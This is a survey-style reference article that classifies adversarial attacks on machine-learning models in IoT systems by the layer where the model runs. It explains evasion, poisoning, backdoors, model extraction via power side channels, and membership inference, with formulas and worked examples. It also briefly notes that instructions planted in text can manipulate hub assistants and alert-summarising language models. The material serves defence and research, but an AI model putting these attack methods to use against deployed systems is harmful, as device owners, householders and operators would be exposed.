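# Adversarial attacks on machine learning in IoT systems, classified by device, gateway, fog and cloud layer

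## Where machine learning runs in an IoT system and how it can be attacked

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of physical objects that carry sensors or motors and exchange data over a network. Examples include door cameras, thermostats, heart monitors, electricity meters and waterworks pumps. Many of these systems now use machine learning, meaning programs whose behaviour comes from examples rather than rules written by a programmer. A camera runs one such program, called a model, to tell a person from a cat. The router it connects to may run another to tell ordinary traffic from a break-in.

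Adversarial machine learning is the study of how attackers deliberately make models fail or extract information that the models' owners meant to keep private. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides the field's standard vocabulary and catalogues the main attacks and defences. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of learning, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, but not by the machine on which the model runs. That machine matters in an IoT system because it is much easier to take a camera off an outside wall than to get into the data centre that trained its model.

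The number of IoT devices is large but often overstated. *State of enterprise IoT* (IoT Analytics, 2026) reports that 21.1 billion were online at the end of 2025, 45% of them enterprise connections. *State of IoT 2025* (IoT Business News, 2025) had projected the same total from first-half data, up from 18.5 billion in 2024. The figure of 75 billion for 2025 that still circulates is an old forecast, and forecasts in this field have a poor record. *Fog Computing Conceptual Model* (Iorga, Feldman and colleagues, 2018) repeated an estimate of 50 billion devices by 2020, but that estimate included phones and tablets, so it is only loosely comparable.

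### Four layers

The device layer holds the sensors, actuators, cameras and appliances, including any models that run on their chips. These models have to be small. *TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks* (Raghuwanshi, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) puts their memory needs at a few hundred kilobytes. Engineers reach this size by removing parts of a network and storing its numbers at lower precision. The gateway connects the devices at one site to the wider network and can inspect their traffic. In a home, it is usually the router or a smart-home hub. Fog nodes are nearby computers that serve several gateways or sites, and they store, process or train on data before the cloud does. The cloud layer is the remote data centres that train, host and update models for many sites.

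For NIST, Iorga and colleagues define fog computing as a "layered model for enabling ubiquitous access to a shared continuum of scalable computing resources", built from physical or virtual nodes between smart end-devices and centralised cloud services. They count gateways as physical fog nodes, along with switches, routers and servers. This report departs from the NIST model by treating the gateway as a separate layer, because an attacker who takes over a home gateway gets only one household's traffic. Taking over a server that forty households share gives the attacker the data or model updates of all forty, and a way to send something back to each of them.

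Papers use the word "edge" for different parts of an IoT system, so a paper on "edge AI" may concern the device, gateway or fog layer. Iorga and colleagues use it for the end-devices and their users. Raghuwanshi and colleagues distinguish end-devices, whose models work on their own sensor data, from "edge nodes", whose models work on data aggregated from elsewhere. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of distributed learning, uses the word for edge clients, for roadside and industrial edge nodes that do a gateway's work, and for edge servers that combine model updates.

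### From a front-door camera to a security team

Suppose a camera above a front door records one frame of video and then sends it out in network packets.

The first model runs in the camera. It takes a frame, as a grid of pixel values, and outputs a label with a score, such as "person, 0.92". The householder relies on this output because it determines whether their phone alerts them. The rest of the system also relies on it if the camera uploads video only when the model reports a person. Raghuwanshi and colleagues count the reduction in wireless transmission among the main attractions of on-device models. However, uploading less video weakens security, because later models may have no footage of a person whom the camera's model misses.

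Cameras commonly encrypt their video, so the gateway cannot read the frames, but it can still measure the length of the packets, the gaps between them and the addresses they go to. An intrusion detection system (IDS), software that examines traffic or host activity and raises alerts on suspected attacks, may feed those measurements to a model that labels the traffic "normal" or "suspicious". If the model labels the traffic suspicious, the gateway may cut off the camera, and the householder or the internet provider may get a warning.

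Many homes have no fog node, and Iorga and colleagues treat both the fog and cloud layers as optional. If a housing company runs a server for its buildings, that server can hold two kinds of model. One kind analyses video. SecurityInfoWatch's *Real words or buzzwords?*, a trade article on surveillance systems, describes video analysis as spread over cameras, local video servers and the cloud, and assigns the local servers to the fog. The other kind is trained by federated learning, in which participants keep their data and send only model updates to an aggregator that combines them. The forty gateways each train on their own traffic, the server averages their updates, and each gateway downloads the resulting detector. The original packet never reaches the server, but it has a very small effect on the average, on which all forty homes then rely.

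A larger vision model in the camera maker's data centre may take the video clip and return a name or "unknown face". The householder relies on this result, and a smart lock may too. A separate cloud IDS takes connection records from thousands of customers and returns alerts for the company's security staff. The company also trains the next version of the camera's model in the cloud, partly on footage uploaded by customers' cameras, so anyone who can influence that footage has some influence on the future model.

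The last stage is a security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that collect alerts and logs, rank them and decide on a response. A household doesn't have a SOC, but the camera maker, the internet provider or a monitoring firm may. The SOC normally receives only an alert about the frame or packet, made up of a few fields and lines of text, and not the frame or packet itself. A ranking model assigns the alert a priority, or a language model summarises it, and an analyst with several hundred other alerts in the queue relies on the result to choose which to open.

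### Ordinary attacks that pass through a model's input

Most attacks on IoT devices do not involve machine learning. An attacker might guess a camera's factory password or flood a network with traffic until it stops working. Dang and colleagues list many others, including jamming, device theft, sensor spoofing, firmware tampering and the replay of old sensor data. Vassilev and colleagues reserve the term adversarial machine learning for attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of a model, and leave attacks on the surrounding platform to older cybersecurity classifications.

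Attacks on a device and attacks on a model are easy to confuse at the gateway, because a password-guessing attack produces packets and the IDS model takes packets as input. Guessing a camera's password is an attack on the camera, and if the model fails to detect it, that is an ordinary error. If the attacker spaces out the guesses so that the measurements resemble a camera's normal traffic and the model passes them, the attacker also attacks the model by exploiting its weakness. Similarly, a flood is an attack on the detector if the attacker sends it while the detector is collecting training data, so that later floods seem normal. Each attack is classified by the layer of the model it targets, wherever the attacker got in.

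A stolen password can be the first step towards an attack on a model. An attacker who uses one to take control of a camera can choose what the camera sends to every model in the layers above it.

### Four classes of attack

To define the classes precisely, let f be the model and θ (theta) its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model turns an input x, such as the pixel values of a frame, into an output f(x; θ). The correct answer is y. The loss, L(f(x; θ), y), is small when the output agrees with y and large when it does not. Training searches for the θ that minimizes the total loss over the training examples.

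Evasion means changing an input at the time of use so that a trained model gives a wrong output. The parameters stay as they are, and the attacker solves this problem:

find the d that maximises L(f(x + d; θ), y), subject to ‖d‖ ≤ e

Here d is the change, with one number for each number in x, and x + d is the altered input. The size of the change is ‖d‖, and e is the budget, the largest size the attacker allows. Size can be measured in several ways, such as the largest change to any single pixel, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, or the number of pixels changed. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer t, such as "cat" for a burglar, minimises L(f(x + d; θ), t) instead.

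A small d can change a model's output because small changes to many pixels add up. Suppose a simple detector multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values, which range from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and reports a person if the sum is above zero. Shifting every pixel by 0.02 against the sign of its weight lowers the sum by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2. Hardly anyone would notice a 2% change in brightness, but the detector would now miss the person in every frame whose sum was between 0 and 2. Real networks are more complex than this, but an attacker can still compute which direction of change in each pixel raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method takes one step in that direction. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and, after each one, brings the result back within the size limit on d.

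An attack on a camera may use a physical object as the altered input. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed spectacle frames that could let the wearer avoid recognition by a face-recognition system or pass for another person. A door camera that announces known visitors runs this kind of model. The frames are visible, but they can cover only a limited area, and their pattern has to survive changes of distance, angle and light. Attacks on network traffic have different limits because the altered packets must still work as packets.

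People who evade models for gain seem to make little use of the optimisation. In a study that Vassilev and colleagues cite, researchers examined 4,600 web pages about which a commercial phishing detector had been uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, made by cropping, masking and blurring. The formula describes the worst that a capable attacker could do within the budget, which differs from what attackers usually do.

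Poisoning comes earlier, while the model is still learning. The attacker corrupts training data, labels or model updates so that the trained model is wrong. In its general form the problem has one optimisation inside another:

choose P to maximise A(θ*), where θ* is the θ that minimises the total loss over D and P together

D is the clean training data, and P is the set of examples the attacker adds, usually limited in number. θ* denotes the model parameters learned from both. A measures the attacker's success, which might be the model's average error on all inputs or how reliably it gets a single input wrong. The attacker can't change θ* directly and has to predict how adding P will affect the defender's training. This is hard to compute, but there are cruder methods, the simplest of which is to mislabel examples.

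In industrial IoT, for example, detectors that look for attacks on a plant's control system are often retrained on recent sensor data because the equipment drifts with age. During retraining, an attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors so that the detector learns to accept them and raises no alarm during the later, real attack. Poisoning can also create a backdoor, which makes the model err only when a chosen trigger is present. Researchers have used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition. The attacker has to poison the training data and then include the trigger in the input when the model is used.

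Model extraction is the copying of a model's parameters or behaviour. The attacker sends many inputs to a cloud service, records the answers and trains a copy on the pairs. An attacker who has the device can also measure the electromagnetic signals its chip gives off as it computes, and researchers have recovered simple neural networks from such signals. Vassilev and colleagues report theoretical results that exact extraction is impossible and that even a functionally equivalent copy is, in general, prohibitively hard to compute. However, an approximate copy is often good enough to test evasion attacks on.

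In a privacy inference attack, the attacker tries to learn about a model's training or input data from its outputs, updates or internal values. The simplest test of membership, meaning whether a given record was in the training set, uses the model's loss on that record. Training lowers the loss on the examples it uses, so the attacker computes L(f(x; θ), y) and infers that the record was in the set if the result is below a threshold, such as the average loss on the training examples. Suppose a company trains a fall detector on recordings from the homes of people with one neurological disease. Showing that a certain person's recording was in the set would then reveal that they have the disease. Privacy inference also includes estimating what share of the training data has some property and reconstructing pieces of the data.

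### What the attacker knows

Studies of these attacks specify how much the attacker knows about the model. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, architecture and training settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most send inputs and read the outputs. A grey-box attacker falls between the two and may, for example, know the architecture but not the parameters, or know which traffic measurements a detector uses.

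The white-box and grey-box labels are not defined consistently. The chapter on evasion by the same authors describes white-box knowledge as knowledge of architecture and parameters, without mentioning training data. An attacker who has extracted the model from a camera but has never seen its training set is therefore white-box under one description and grey-box under the other. Any reported success rate needs to include the study's own definition of the label it uses.

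Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, since they need only the interface that ordinary users have. Recent methods often need fewer than 1,000 queries. This holds for only some parts of an IoT system. Anyone can buy a camera, and a buyer who can extract its model has white-box access to every camera with the same firmware. A gateway detector, however, may be impossible to query, because a network monitor does not normally report its verdict to the sender of the packet. The attacker must then rely on transfer, which means training a substitute model on similar traffic, developing an attack against it and using that attack on the detector, where it may not work.

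### Integrity, availability and confidentiality

Security engineers group damage into three categories, which do not correspond one to one with the four classes. An attack on integrity makes the model produce outputs that suit the attacker, such as when the camera labels a burglar as a cat. Evasion attacks and backdoors usually target integrity. An attack on availability deprives other users of timely and reliable service. Poisoning can do this by making a model too inaccurate to use. Attackers can also choose inputs that make a model compute for as long as possible, which Vassilev and colleagues call energy-latency attacks. These attacks need only query access and are likely to drain the battery of a battery-powered camera.

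The headings overlap in the case of the plant detector. Vassilev and colleagues discuss it under availability poisoning, but an operator whose detector runs normally and raises no alarm during a real attack might well call that a loss of integrity.

Model extraction and privacy inference both threaten confidentiality. Vassilev and colleagues classify both under "privacy", as is common in the field, although a stolen model need not expose any person's data. The distinction matters in practice because differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single record can influence the result, limits membership inference by design but does not guarantee protection against model theft.

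## How attacks are assigned to layers

Surveys of IoT security commonly sort attacks by layer but define the layers differently. Some divide a system by function, into the parts that sense, carry and use data, while others divide it by machine, into device, gateway, fog and cloud. Radio jamming and password theft fit either scheme. An attack on a machine learning model is harder to place, and most functional schemes have no obvious layer for it.

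### Layers by function

*Challenges and Opportunities in Securing the Industrial Internet of Things* (Serror, Hack et al., 2021) reports that a model with perception, network and application layers "has prevailed". The perception layer contains the sensors and actuators, the network layer carries their data, and the application layer provides the services that use it. The paper lists hardware tampering and false identities under perception, interception and misrouting under network, and malicious code and data leaks under application. Denial of service is a separate category that spans the layers, since an attacker can jam a sensor's radio, overload a router or flood a cloud service. The paper's lists don't include any attacks on machine learning models.

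*Better Safe Than Never*, a 2023 survey devoted to adversarial machine learning in IoT, also separates attacks on layers from attacks on models. It describes the same three layers and assigns port scans, eavesdropping and jamming to them, then classifies attacks on models by phase and by the attacker's knowledge and goal. The separation in the other survey might therefore not be due simply to its subject, industrial security in general.

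*Consumer, Commercial and Industrial IoT (In)Security* (Xenofontos et al., 2021) describes an earlier taxonomy that lists adversarial examples under the application layer, next to attacks on login routines, because both target software. By that reasoning, attacks on a classifier on a camera's chip and on one in a data centre would share a layer. Xenofontos and colleagues instead use device, infrastructure, communication and service layers, and focus on the layer where an attack materialises. It isn't clear whether an attack using a sticker held up to a camera materialises at the lens or in the classifier.

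Another version adds a middleware layer between the network and application layers to process and store data and make decisions. In *A Holistic Review of Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks in IoT Networks*, Khazane and colleagues (2024) consider this layer the best place for security systems based on machine learning because it has the most computing power, and they name it as a target of adversarial attacks for the same reason. This connects models to a layer, but it fits only models that need a lot of computing power, because the small models that run on sensors belong to the perception layer. Khazane and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's knowledge, goal, capability and strategy, not by layer. Their table of twenty studies lists the type of security system, the model and the dataset, but for location it lists only whether the network was "IoT" or "IIoT" (industrial IoT).

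*A Review of Resilient IoT Systems* (2025), a preprint without peer review, assigns poisoning and evasion mostly to the application layer and a separate "learning" layer. The learning layer groups all models together, whatever machine they run on. The preprint includes an experiment with a classifier trained on ToN-IoT, a public dataset of IoT telemetry. Projected gradient descent cut the classifier's accuracy from 99.96% to 0.6% by changing each measurement by at most 0.05. Because the experiment altered values in a dataset, the result is the same whether the classifier is meant for a thermostat or a data centre, although a real attacker's chance of making those changes would be very different in the two cases.

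Using more layers does not make attacks much easier to assign. *Empowering IoT Security* (Ieropoulos, Anthi and colleagues, 2026) adopts a seven-layer model from Cisco, IBM and Intel, while noting that no IoT layering is universally accepted. From the bottom up, the layers are physical devices; communication chips and processors; edge computing; storage; access control; gateways and dashboards; and business processes. This puts the gateway above storage and access control, although it is usually in the same building as the devices.

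Ieropoulos and colleagues' table of attacks by layer mainly lists malware, password guessing, interception, ransomware, phishing and flooding. Machine learning appears only in layer 3, edge computing, where the one listed attack is "data manipulation". That phrase could cover a sticker that fools an image classifier, a mislabelled training set or a tampered database, and the table also uses it for storage. The paper's own detector doesn't fit the table because it runs on a microcontroller, a small single-chip computer that belongs to layers 1 and 2.

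### Layers by machine

Sorting attacks by machine ties each one to equipment that somebody owns, can reach and has to repair. *Securing the Internet of Medical Things (IoMT)* (2025) sorts attacks on medical equipment into sensor, gateway, cloud and visualisation layers. It also treats the channel between each pair of neighbouring layers as a separate attack surface, so altering a heart monitor's readings on their way to the gateway counts as an attack on the channel rather than on either machine. Dang and colleagues assign defences by machine, with light filtering and checks on device software near the devices, rate limits and anomaly screening at gateways, and checks on combined updates at servers.

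When NIST announced its fog model, it acknowledged that there was no consensus on how fog, mist and edge computing differ. Any scheme that assigns attacks to layers therefore has to define each layer by what a machine does in the system.

### The rule and the record

This classification scheme is the reference's own synthesis. An attack belongs to the layer where the attacked model runs, meaning the model whose output, parameters or training data the attacker wants to change or learn. An attack during training belongs to the layer of the machine that does the training. In federated learning, this is the aggregator's layer, because the shared model is formed there. If a corrupted model later spreads to many gateways, the attack keeps its original layer, and the record lists the spread as a consequence.

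The record of an attack also lists the entry point, the model's job, the phase (training or use), the attacker's knowledge and the property harmed. The entry point is where the attacker's input or access enters the system, which may be a channel between two machines. The record includes the model's job because a face recogniser and a traffic detector on the same machine accept quite different inputs. Vassilev and colleagues also classify attacks by the last three entries. The property harmed is usually availability, integrity or confidentiality. For generative models, a presentation by Vassilev adds misuse, which means getting round the owner's restrictions on the model.

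*Trust in Edge-Enabled IoT Security* (2026) provides a precedent for classifying an attack's target separately from its layer. It sorts attacks on trust by whether they target a device, data or a service. It also allows an attack to have two layers. For example, a Sybil attack, in which one attacker poses as many participants, falls under both network and application.

Each step of an attack has its own record. For example, extracting a model and then using the copy for evasion are recorded separately, even if both involve the same camera. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks on phones and other devices, instead lists each study once, under its main technical contribution. It places a study that covers both steps under intellectual property. This is reasonable for sorting papers, but someone looking up evasion would miss the study.

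### Three test cases

Suppose a burglar wears a jacket with a printed sticker. The camera above the door has no model and sends its frames to the manufacturer's data centre, where a classifier mislabels the burglar as a cat. This attack belongs to the cloud layer because the classifier runs there. Its entry point is the device, the model's task is image classification, the phase is use and the property harmed is integrity. The knowledge entry depends on how the burglar designed the sticker. It is black-box if he sent test pictures to the service and read the outputs.

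The camera in this example works correctly, since it records the sticker like any other part of the scene. If the camera ran the classifier itself, the same sticker would be an attack on the device layer, and the burglar might have bought a camera and extracted the model from it beforehand. If both machines classify the frame, there are two attacks, because a sticker that fools one model may not fool the other.

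In the next case, a housing company's server collects temperature readings from forty homes and trains a model to recognise failing boilers. An attacker takes over the sensors in five homes and sends false readings for a month, so that the model learns to treat a certain fault as normal. The attacker again enters through the device, but this is a poisoning attack on the fog layer because the model is on a fog node and the false readings arrive during training. If the attacker sends them after training has finished, the attack is evasion of the same fog model.

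*Zero-Trust Agentic Federated Learning for Secure IIoT Defense Systems* (2025) assumes a similar arrangement on a larger scale. Each fog node combines information from the devices in its region, and a cloud layer coordinates the fog nodes. The attacker controls fewer than half of the devices and may flip between 10% and 50% of labels or tamper with the model updates. All of these attacks start at a device, and the false contributions first mix with legitimate ones at the fog node.

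The Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card, is the hardest case to assign to a layer. *Adversarial RL for Port-Scan Evasion* (North, Kaluskar and colleagues, 2026) describes three detectors run on a Pi as "edge-deployed". An attack program learned by trial and error to get most of its port-scan probes, which look for open network services, past the detectors. The layer depends on which traffic the Pi was checking. The detectors classified probes sent to the Pi itself, and the paper describes no other devices behind it, so under the rule this is an attack on the device layer. The same software would be a gateway detector if it ran on a box that carried a household's traffic. The experiment is still useful evidence about gateways because the models do a gateway detector's job, but it does not show how well they would work on traffic from twenty appliances at once.

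The hardware used in an experiment does not determine an attack's layer, because the same board can represent different layers. *Think Fast* (2025) uses two Raspberry Pi 4 boards with 8 GB of memory as stand-ins for a gateway. *REAL-IoT* (2025) uses four boards of the same model as IoT devices, a fifth as the attacker and a Mac as the gateway.

In the knowledge entry, the attacker that North and colleagues call "white-box" would count as grey-box by most other studies' definitions, because it has access to all 154 measurements the detector uses but not to the detector's parameters.

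### What a single layer label would hide

If one label covered both the entry point and the attacked model, the sticker and the false boiler readings would probably both count as device attacks. The camera maker might then spend money on tamper-proof casings and signed firmware, neither of which affects the sticker attack. Retraining the cloud classifier on pictures of such stickers might help, and the maker could do that without changing the cameras. The label would also mislead readers about what the attacker can learn, because taking the camera apart reveals nothing about the parameters of a model in a data centre.

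Recording only the attacked model, by contrast, would make the boiler attack appear as an attack on the fog server, and an investigator might search the server for a break-in that never happened. Software checks on the forty sensors could expose the five that the attacker controls, but not a sensor that someone warmed with a hairdryer, because its software would be intact. To detect the warmed sensor, the server has to compare readings across homes, so the company needs one defence at the entry point and another at the model.

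### Six places where models run

The table has six rows for four layers because smart-home hubs and SOCs have their own rows. A smart-home hub is a kind of gateway, but its models interpret requests from people, whereas a traffic detector on the same box reads packet measurements. A SOC's models belong to the cloud layer when they run in a remote data centre, but they work on alerts and log text. The binding constraint is the condition that most restricts the choice of model or defence.

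| Place | Typical model | Attacker access | Main attacks | Binding constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Small classifier for images, sound or sensor readings | Buys or steals a device, or changes what it senses | Evasion, model extraction, changes to stored parameters | Memory, energy and response time |
| Gateway | Traffic detector | Sends packets from outside or from a captured device, and seldom sees the verdict | Evasion, poisoning during retraining | Speed of traffic and encrypted contents |
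| Smart-home hub | Speech or language model that turns requests into commands | Plays sounds in the room, or plants text that the assistant reads | Evasion, manipulation through instructions | Has to accept loosely worded requests from people |
| Fog node | Shared detector, video analysis or federated model | Controls some of the participants, or the node itself | Poisoning, backdoors, privacy inference | Honest participants differ widely |
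| Cloud detector | Large detector for many sites | Sends traffic or records from a customer's site, or queries an open interface | Evasion, poisoning, model extraction | Delay, and training data of uncertain origin |
| SOC | Alert ranker or language model that summarises alerts | Sets off alerts, or writes text that ends up in logs | Evasion through low ranking, floods of alerts, manipulation through log text | Analysts' time |

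On small devices, limited resources can rule out a defence that works elsewhere. *AdvScan* (2026), a paper on detecting adversarial inputs to very small models, objects to defences that transform every input before classification, because the extra computation, memory and delay may be too much for a small device.

The gateway row departs from the common assumption that a black-box attacker can see a model's outputs, which a real gateway seldom reveals. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (2026), a paper on evading IoT traffic detectors, makes this assumption. North and colleagues also let their attacker see the detector's verdict on each probe, and they say this fits long reconnaissance or an attacker who can practise on a similar system.

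Malicious updates are hard to screen out at the fog node because many screening methods assume that honest updates resemble one another, as Dang and colleagues explain. A household with unusual appliances may send an honest update that looks like an attack.

An attack can belong to more than one row. *Differential Privacy for Secure Machine Learning in Healthcare IoT-Cloud Systems* (2025), for example, treats inference attacks on models as a threat to both intermediate nodes and the cloud. It adds that if an intermediate node handles several patients' data without keeping each patient's data separate, an attacker may be able to correlate them.

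### How resources decide placement

Engineers choose where to put a model mainly by what the machine can run, and this choice also decides what attackers can reach. Nawasra and Abualkibash (2026), in *A Deployment-Aware Feasibility Framework for Machine Learning-Based IoT Intrusion Detection*, offer a formula for the choice, the Deployment Feasibility Score:

DFS = wc·C + wm·M + wl·L

C is the model's demand for computation, M its demand for memory and L its sensitivity to latency, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The weights wc, wm and wl add up to 1 and differ by layer. A score of 1.0 to 2.0 means high feasibility, 2.1 to 3.5 moderate and 3.6 to 5.0 low. Nawasra and Abualkibash use three layers, which they call edge (IoT devices), fog/gateway and cloud.

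One of their examples is a convolutional neural network, a type of deep model, with C = 5, M = 4 and L = 4:

- Edge: 0.40 × 5 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.25 × 4 = 4.40
- Fog/gateway: 0.35 × 5 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.35 × 4 = 4.35
- Cloud: 0.25 × 5 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.50 × 4 = 4.25

All three scores mean low feasibility, yet the paper recommends deep models for the cloud. (A later table gives 4.45 for the same edge case, apparently a slip.) Because the weights add up to 1, the score in this example is always 4 + wc, which cannot fall below 4, so no choice of weights would change the rating. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, has 3 for all three demands and so scores 3.0 at every layer. The example therefore ranks models by how demanding they are but gives almost no guidance on where to put them.

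The trouble is that the example uses the same C, M and L everywhere, whereas the paper's own formulas scale them to each platform. For memory, the formula is:

M = min(5, ⌈5 × memory the model needs / memory the platform has⌉)

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up to a whole number. Nawasra and Abualkibash cite measurements of a neural network that uses 6.89 KB of the 1 GB of working memory on a Raspberry Pi 3B+. The formula gives that network an M of 1, but the example assumes 4. On a cloud server, C might well also be 1. With L still at 4, the cloud score would be 0.25 + 0.25 + 2.00 = 2.50, or moderate feasibility, which is closer to the paper's advice.

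The formula for L contradicts the accompanying description. Under the formula, L rises as the model uses more of the time allowed, so a job with hours to spare scores 1, but the description gives 4 or 5 to jobs that can wait. In the cloud, where L has half the weight, this discrepancy could decide the result.

The hardware figures also limit how well the score applies to small devices. Nawasra and Abualkibash take them from separate published test platforms. The edge machines, some of which are boards with AI accelerators, have 4 to 32 GB of memory, and the fog machines have 1 to 16 GB. The figures do not cover microcontrollers, whose models have to fit in a few hundred kilobytes. The Raspberry Pi 3B+, which the paper calls an "edge gateway", has too little memory for the edge range and is at the bottom of the fog range.

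Measurements on the actual machine are a better guide than the type of model. In the results that Nawasra and Abualkibash cite, the neural network took 300 milliseconds per prediction on the Pi, and LightGBM, a model built from decision trees, took 27. The network was 1.5 percentage points more accurate but used about twelve times as much energy. On the same kind of board, however, North and colleagues found that their tree-based detector was the slowest, at 10.7 network flows a second against 23.1 for the convolutional network. It was also the largest, at 14.5 MB, more than fifty times the size of the model of the same type in the other measurements.

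## Attacks on models that run on the device

Most small devices run on microcontrollers, which have much less memory than a Raspberry Pi. Raghuwanshi and colleagues estimate that about 250 billion microcontrollers are in use, and that about 2 billion devices ran small machine-learning models in 2022. *The Weight of a Bit* (Breier, Kučerák and Hou, 2026) describes microcontrollers that classify images with only a few kilobytes of working memory. Chips of this class often draw only milliwatts of power. An attacker can reach such a model by changing what the sensor picks up, by working on the chip itself or by getting an altered model installed.

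### From sensor to action

Suppose the front-door camera contains a microcontroller of this kind. Preprocessing code shrinks each frame and rescales the pixel values to the model's input range. The model multiplies these values by its stored weights, adds up the results over several layers and gives each label a score. A few lines of ordinary code then compare the "person" score with a threshold and either wake the radio to upload the clip or let the camera go back to sleep.

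Attackers can also target the preprocessing code that prepares a model's input. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a review of attacks on phones and other devices, includes a 2023 study that did this in phone apps by changing image settings. The attack worked on 81.56% of 320 apps and required no knowledge of their models.

To fit a model into the chip, engineers store its weights at low precision, which they call quantisation. Training normally uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold a value as digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. Breier and colleagues give the usual conversion to whole numbers:

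q = round(r / S) + Z

Here r is the original weight, S is a scale factor, Z is the integer that represents zero, and q is the integer the chip stores. An 8-bit q lies between −128 and 127. With S = 0.01 and Z = 0, a weight of 0.3729 becomes 37, which the device treats as 0.37. The model shrinks to a quarter of its 32-bit size and can keep almost the same accuracy if engineers choose S and Z well. Four-bit weights halve the size again but leave only 16 values for each weight.

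### Attacks through the physical world

In the evasion formula, the attacker adds a change d directly to the input x. A burglar in front of a camera can't do that. He can wear or hold up a pattern, but the distance, angle, light and lens all alter it before the model receives any numbers. A pattern that works in only one position fails as soon as he takes another step. He therefore needs one that works on average over many conditions:

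find the d that maximises the average of L(f(t(x + d); θ), y) over many t

Each t is one way the scene might change the picture, such as a ten-degree turn in dim light with some sensor noise. The averaging makes the problem harder because a single d has to work for every t. Attackers usually compensate by letting d be visible. As *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) explains, a patch covers a limited region, but its colours can change with little or no limit.

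*A Review of Adversarial Example Detection in IoT Sensor Networks* (Xu and Li, 2026) describes the different conditions that attacks on other sensors must meet. An audio attack must still work after passing through the air and the microphone, and must take into account what people nearby can hear. A radio attack must account for channel conditions, modulation, noise and differences between receivers.

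*From Pixels to Reality* (2026) describes an attack on a commercial face-recognition camera using patches displayed on a phone screen. A server takes between ten minutes and an hour to compute several patches for each participant, who holds the phone near the mouth while the camera tries to verify the face. The protocol called for five patches per participant and method, with five trials of each patch. The attack caused live recognition failures on the camera. The tests also covered Face++, a commercial recognition service, and MobileFaceNet, a small recognition network.

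The attacker needs only the phone once at the door. A recognition failure helps someone on a watch list, but getting through a locked door would require impersonating a resident, which is usually harder. The result belongs to the device layer only if the camera does the matching itself.

An attacker can develop an adversarial pattern in the real scene instead of simulating the conditions. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) does this with a projector. It compares the method with patterns designed on a computer and examines how projector strength, ambient light, camera distance, camera angle and the surface affect the attack.

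In *Adversarial attacks and defenses on ML- and hardware-based IoT device fingerprinting*, Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to distinguish 45 Raspberry Pis running identical software by tiny differences in hardware performance. An operator could use such a model to spot an impostor device. Temperature changes did not disrupt the identification, but standard evasion attacks, which require access to the recorded measurements, made one device pass for another with a success rate of up to 88%.

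To alter the measurements, however, an attacker needs access to them on the device, on the network or wherever the model runs. Adversarial training combined with distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of an earlier one, cut the attack success rate to about 18% in the worst case. Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues also cite a 2021 study in which targeted attacks on a model that identifies devices by their radio signals succeeded more than 80% of the time. A change that fools such a model when made directly to the signal data may not survive transmission.

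Compressing a model does not appear to remove its vulnerability to adversarial inputs. *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that adversarial inputs computed on powerful machines also work on Raspberry Pis and on the ESP32, a cheap microcontroller with Wi-Fi. An attacker therefore doesn't need to compute them on the target device.

### Copying the model off the chip

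An attacker who holds the device can try to read the model from its storage, and gets an exact copy if the maker has left the memory unlocked. The large-scale evidence comes from phones. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* describes a 2024 study that analysed more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. More advanced methods, which read memory at runtime or use side channels, worked in the laboratory but often failed on real apps.

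Having a copy of the model makes evasion much easier. In another 2024 study in the review, researchers converted 92.6% of 244 compiled phone models back into a form that let them compute gradients. White-box projected gradient descent then succeeded 89.03% of the time, compared with 10.23% for ordinary black-box attacks.

Even a locked chip leaks information, because its power use depends slightly on the numbers it handles. Correlation power analysis uses this leak to recover a model's weights. The attacker feeds in known inputs, records a trace of the chip's power use during each run, and tests every possible value of one weight. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values. Attackers commonly assume that power use rises with the number of ones in the binary result. If the input is 3, a weight of 5 gives 15, which is 1111 in binary and has four ones, while a weight of 6 gives 18, which is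 10010 and has two. The attacker predicts the number of ones for each candidate weight over many inputs and keeps the candidate whose predictions best match the traces.

Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, tested how well this works against complete, trained networks. They simulated the leakage and gave the attacker noise-free measurements, which no real attacker would have. Copying a simple eight-layer network well enough to match its accuracy took 5,000 traces, and copying VGG-11, an image classifier with 11 layers, took 20,000. Even 200,000 traces were not enough for ResNet-18, which has 21 layers by their count. An attack on the standard cipher AES needs fewer than ten traces. With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than ten million. At ten classifications a second, recording that many would take more than eleven days without interruption.

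Depth makes the attack harder because the data vary less with each layer, so the traces differ less between candidate weights, and mistakes in early layers carry into later ones. Floating-point arithmetic also makes it harder, because adding a small product to a large running total may change nothing after rounding, and then several candidate weights give the same sum. The simulated models used 16-bit floating-point numbers. A microcontroller that adds whole numbers avoids most of this rounding, so its weights are probably easier to recover than these figures suggest.

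*Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) reports that earlier researchers recovered neural networks from several microcontrollers by measuring their power use. Qaiss and colleagues object that past attacks recovered only a few weights, usually from shallow layers of small models, and that nobody has yet extracted a complete trained model of realistic depth from a device. Both accounts can be true if the microcontroller networks were small and shallow, as many are. A model that recognises one spoken word may therefore be at more risk than a deep image classifier.

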